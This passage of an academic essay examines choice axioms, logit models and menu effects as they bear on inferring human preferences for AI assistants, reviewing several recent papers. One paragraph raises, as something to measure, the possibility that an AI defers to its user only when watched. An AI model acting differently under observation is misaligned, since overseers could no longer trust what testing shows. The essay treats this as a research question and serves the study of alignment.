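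Balancing the menus doesn't help a logit model learn manners. Suppose Sen's dinner guest is offered one apple half of the time and two apples the other half. She always leaves the apple when it is the last one and always takes one when there are two. The best-fitting logit model gives each apple 0.71 times the strength of taking nothing, so it assigns her actual choice a probability of only 59% in either situation. Although her behavior is perfectly consistent, she appears in the model as nearly indifferent and very noisy, and a system that acted on the model would have no reason to leave the last apple for anyone.

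The context logit can fit this guest's choices perfectly by making apples more attractive when they form a larger part of the menu, but that is the wrong rule. If she can take nothing, a pear or one of two apples, then apples are half of the menu, just as they were when only one was left. Unless the model has also been trained on menus with pears, it predicts that she will refuse an apple, even though taking one would leave another for the next guest. To predict this choice correctly, the model needs an attribute for being the last of its kind, which someone has to think to include.

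Defenders of the simpler model can also reply that a flexible one may treat people's errors as values. If seeing a large slice leads the dieter to take a small one, the context logit will assign small slices a higher utility for her when large ones are available. A system that maximises these adjusted utilities will cater to her temptation. A system that ignores the adjustments will serve the dieter better but the polite guest worse, because the guest's adjustment reflects her manners. The fitted numbers do not distinguish the guest's manners from the dieter's temptation.

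The voting districts provide a rare test of this reply, because small groups of people also ranked six larger sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues inferred utilities from the pairwise choices and checked them against those rankings. Kendall's τ measures the agreement, and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones. It was 0.16 for Bradley–Terry, 0.29 for the context logit, 0.62 for the cognitive model and 0.53 for the hybrid. If there were no ties, the inferred order was right for about 58%, 64%, 81% and 76% of pairs, respectively.

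The context logit predicted the held-back choices better than the cognitive model, yet it recovered people's rankings much less well. So the worry is justified, because a model can fit choices well and still give a poor estimate of the judgements or preferences behind them. This result doesn't favour the logit model, though, which came last. The three models with menu effects also needed a penalty on their extra parameters before their utilities agreed well with the rankings. The study used only six sets of districts, and compactness is a judgement rather than a taste, so the result needs repeating with things people want.

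The strongest reason not to commit firmly to the axiom early is that doing so affects what data the designer collects. If she assumes the constant-ratio rule, she needs only pairs. Pairs can reveal odds that contradict one another, but not whether a third option changes the choice between the other two. A few repeated questions on menus of three would let her check this with little extra work. She can also relax the assumption gradually. Tomlinson and Benson use a penalty that holds the numbers in A at zero unless the data clearly favour other values, so the model starts close to the ordinary logit and moves away from it only with evidence. For a narrow task with balanced menus and few attributes, the ordinary logit may be all she needs.

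### Descriptions, welfare and constraints

Much of this dispute confuses separate uses of the axiom. As a description of how people choose, it is a hypothesis that experiments have often refuted. As part of a definition of welfare, it means that what is better for a person follows one ranking, which is the same on every menu. As a constraint on an AI system, it requires the system's own recommendations to follow a single ranking.

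A designer can accept any of these without the others. The dieter's choices violate contraction consistency, but if her morning judgement defines her welfare, one ranking describes what is good for her, and an assistant that orders dessert for her should follow it. If an assistant choosing for the polite guest treats "an apple" as one option and follows one ranking, it will either take the last apple or never take any. It serves her well only if it breaks the axiom or treats the last apple as a separate option.

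Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring Their Alignment*, treat the axiom as a constraint. They want an assistant in a car to suggest the most useful object from whatever is available, such as an umbrella when it rains. Language models are sensitive to the order in which a prompt lists the options, so if a model is simply asked to choose, its answers may not fit any ranking. Karnysheva and colleagues instead ask the model about every pair of objects, in both orders, and use the answers to build a ranking that allows ties.

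Their two main methods handle contradictions differently. Suppose the language model ranks five objects consistently, except that it puts the fifth above the first. One method gives an object a point for each object it beats and half a point for each tie. The scores are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which keeps most of the order. The other method treats two objects as tied whenever a chain of answers leads from each to the other. The inconsistent answer creates a loop through all five objects, so they are all tied.

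Both methods guarantee consistent choices from a fixed list of objects. However, the points method is a Borda count, so adding an object to the list can reverse the ranking of two others. Karnysheva and colleagues assume for convenience that the user's preferences are complete and transitive. If they aren't, the constraint makes the assistant's preferences more orderly than the user's, so the assistant can't represent all of the user's preferences.

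### What a violation by an AI agent reveals

Once AI agents shop or book travel for people, an outsider may want to know whose preferences they follow. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, proposes using violations of the constant-ratio rule to find out. In his model, the user and the AI each have logit-style preferences. The AI follows the user's preferences with probability α, which he calls compliance, and its own otherwise.

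If α is 0 or 1, or if the two sets of preferences are the same, the AI's choices obey the constant-ratio rule. In every other case they break it somewhere, for the same reason that a mixed population does. In Suleymanov's example, the user gives x, y and z strengths in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, the AI gives them 1 to 2 to 3, and α is a half:

| | x, y, z from the full menu | x, y from the pair |
|---|---|---|
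| User | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 3/5, 2/5 |
| AI's own preferences | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| AI's observed choices | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7/15, 8/15 |

The AI chooses x and y equally often from the full menu, but y more often from the pair. Suleymanov measures the violation by

P(x, S) · P(y, T) − P(y, S) · P(x, T),

where S is the full menu and T the pair. The result is 1/45, and it would be zero if the ratio stayed the same. He then computes the expression twice more, taking the probabilities for one menu from the AI and for the other from the user, and adds the two results to get 2/45. The first number divided by the second is α, here a half. With α known, an analyst can subtract the user's part from the AI's choices and read off the AI's own preferences.

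If there are at least four options, the analyst can recover both sets of preferences in almost all cases without the user's choices, but can't tell which set is the user's. Suleymanov suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory and in use, since an AI might defer to its user only when somebody is watching.

The inference depends on the user obeying the constant-ratio rule. Suppose she breaks it by choosing A and B equally often from the pair, but 40% and 58% of the time when D is available. Her assistant copies her 95% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Suleymanov's formula then estimates the assistant's compliance at 49%. As the assistant gets closer to always copying her, the estimate approaches one half, because the violation it copies from her counts once in the formula's numerator and twice in its denominator.

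In the laboratory, an analyst can catch this mistake by testing the user's choices first. Suleymanov notes that the experimenter can even simulate a user who obeys the rule, so the assumption carries little risk there. The risk is greater when only the AI's choices are visible. Suppose an assistant shops for a couple with a shared account and faithfully follows one partner's tastes on 70% of occasions and the other's on the rest. If each partner obeys the rule, the method will recover both partners' preferences, but the analyst will wrongly attribute one set to the AI.

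Even then, there is one way to check Suleymanov's model. Any mixture of logit models satisfies regularity, so if adding an option raises the AI's probability of choosing an existing one, the model is false for that AI. This could happen because the AI copies a user who is susceptible to decoys, or because the AI is susceptible itself, as GPT-4 was with job candidates.

In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) offer another diagnosis, that the AI has stable preferences but misreads the menu. If asked for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, it might interpret "economics" too broadly and recommend an article from a political science journal. The AI picks its favourite from the menu as it understands it. Kops and Tsakas assume only that adding options to a menu never removes anything from the AI's reading of it.

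Some preferences can still be recovered. If the AI recommends y from one menu and x from a larger menu that includes the first, it must have considered y both times, so it prefers x to y. Other preferences may remain unknown. Kops and Tsakas point out that all of an AI's recommendations may therefore agree with the user's preferences while its own preferences differ. This could matter when a developer corrects the misreading, because an assistant that ranks juice above the user's favourite tea can't reveal this in its recommendations until it recognises juice on a menu.

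If the assumption about larger menus holds and the AI always recommends an available option, even from menus with one option, then it satisfies WARP. It must recognise each option when that option is offered alone, so by the assumption its reading of any menu includes every option there, and whatever it picks must be the best of them. If an AI always picks an available option and still violates WARP, then in this framework it must sometimes overlook options on longer menus that it recognises on shorter ones. Without the assumption, we can't infer anything about the AI's preferences from the fact that it always recommends available options, since it may have considered only the option it named.

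A violation of WARP could mean that an AI has aims of its own, that it skips parts of long lists, or that it is faithfully copying a polite user. Satisfying WARP doesn't show that the AI shares its user's preferences either, because an AI that always chose what its user liked least would also satisfy it. Comparing the AI's choices with the user's on the same menus is more informative than any test of the AI's consistency alone.

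### The case against preferences as the target

All these methods aim to find out what a person prefers and have the AI act on it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this is the wrong aim. A preference only ranks one option above another, and without the reasons for the ranking, a system can't tell how the person would want it to handle a new case. People build their preferences from values such as health, honesty or beauty, and sometimes these values don't determine which option is better. For example, someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may not have a ranking of the two.

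Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs those evaluations against one another as far as she can in that context, and then decides. A menu effect can arise at the weighing stage without being an error. They would have the AI aim to meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. Everyone affected should negotiate those standards. They accept that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

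Later work has built on the proposal. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) treats an annotator who compares two chatbot answers as judging how well they meet some criterion, not as reporting what the eventual users want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) adds that standards for a role may sometimes override preferences.

Developers would still have to infer standards largely from people's judgements, which also depend on the menu. In the rectangle experiments, decoys swayed people's judgements of which shape was largest, even though that question has a correct answer. But a clear standard makes such errors identifiable, because a rectangle's area doesn't depend on the shapes beside it. For qualities like area or the factual accuracy of a chatbot's answer, a designer can require scores that don't depend on the menu, even though her annotators' choices do. She can't do this for a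 comparative standard, like "don't take the largest slice".

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest learning from imperfect choices by assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. They think this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour and simplicity together can't identify preferences. De Peuter and colleagues' cognitive model makes an assumption of this kind, and its success with the district rankings supports the idea. But the assumption is still normative, and Armstrong and Mindermann said that some normative assumption is necessary. It also doesn't help much with the dieter, who may have all the time she needs and still be torn.

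A standard for good assistants might settle her case by requiring the assistant to help people keep to plans they made in a calm moment. At dinner, she might object that nobody asked her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that she should have had a say in negotiating the standard. But she would then have to decide in advance how much her later wishes should count. Bernheim and Rangel found the same difficulty in asking a person which of her choices to respect.
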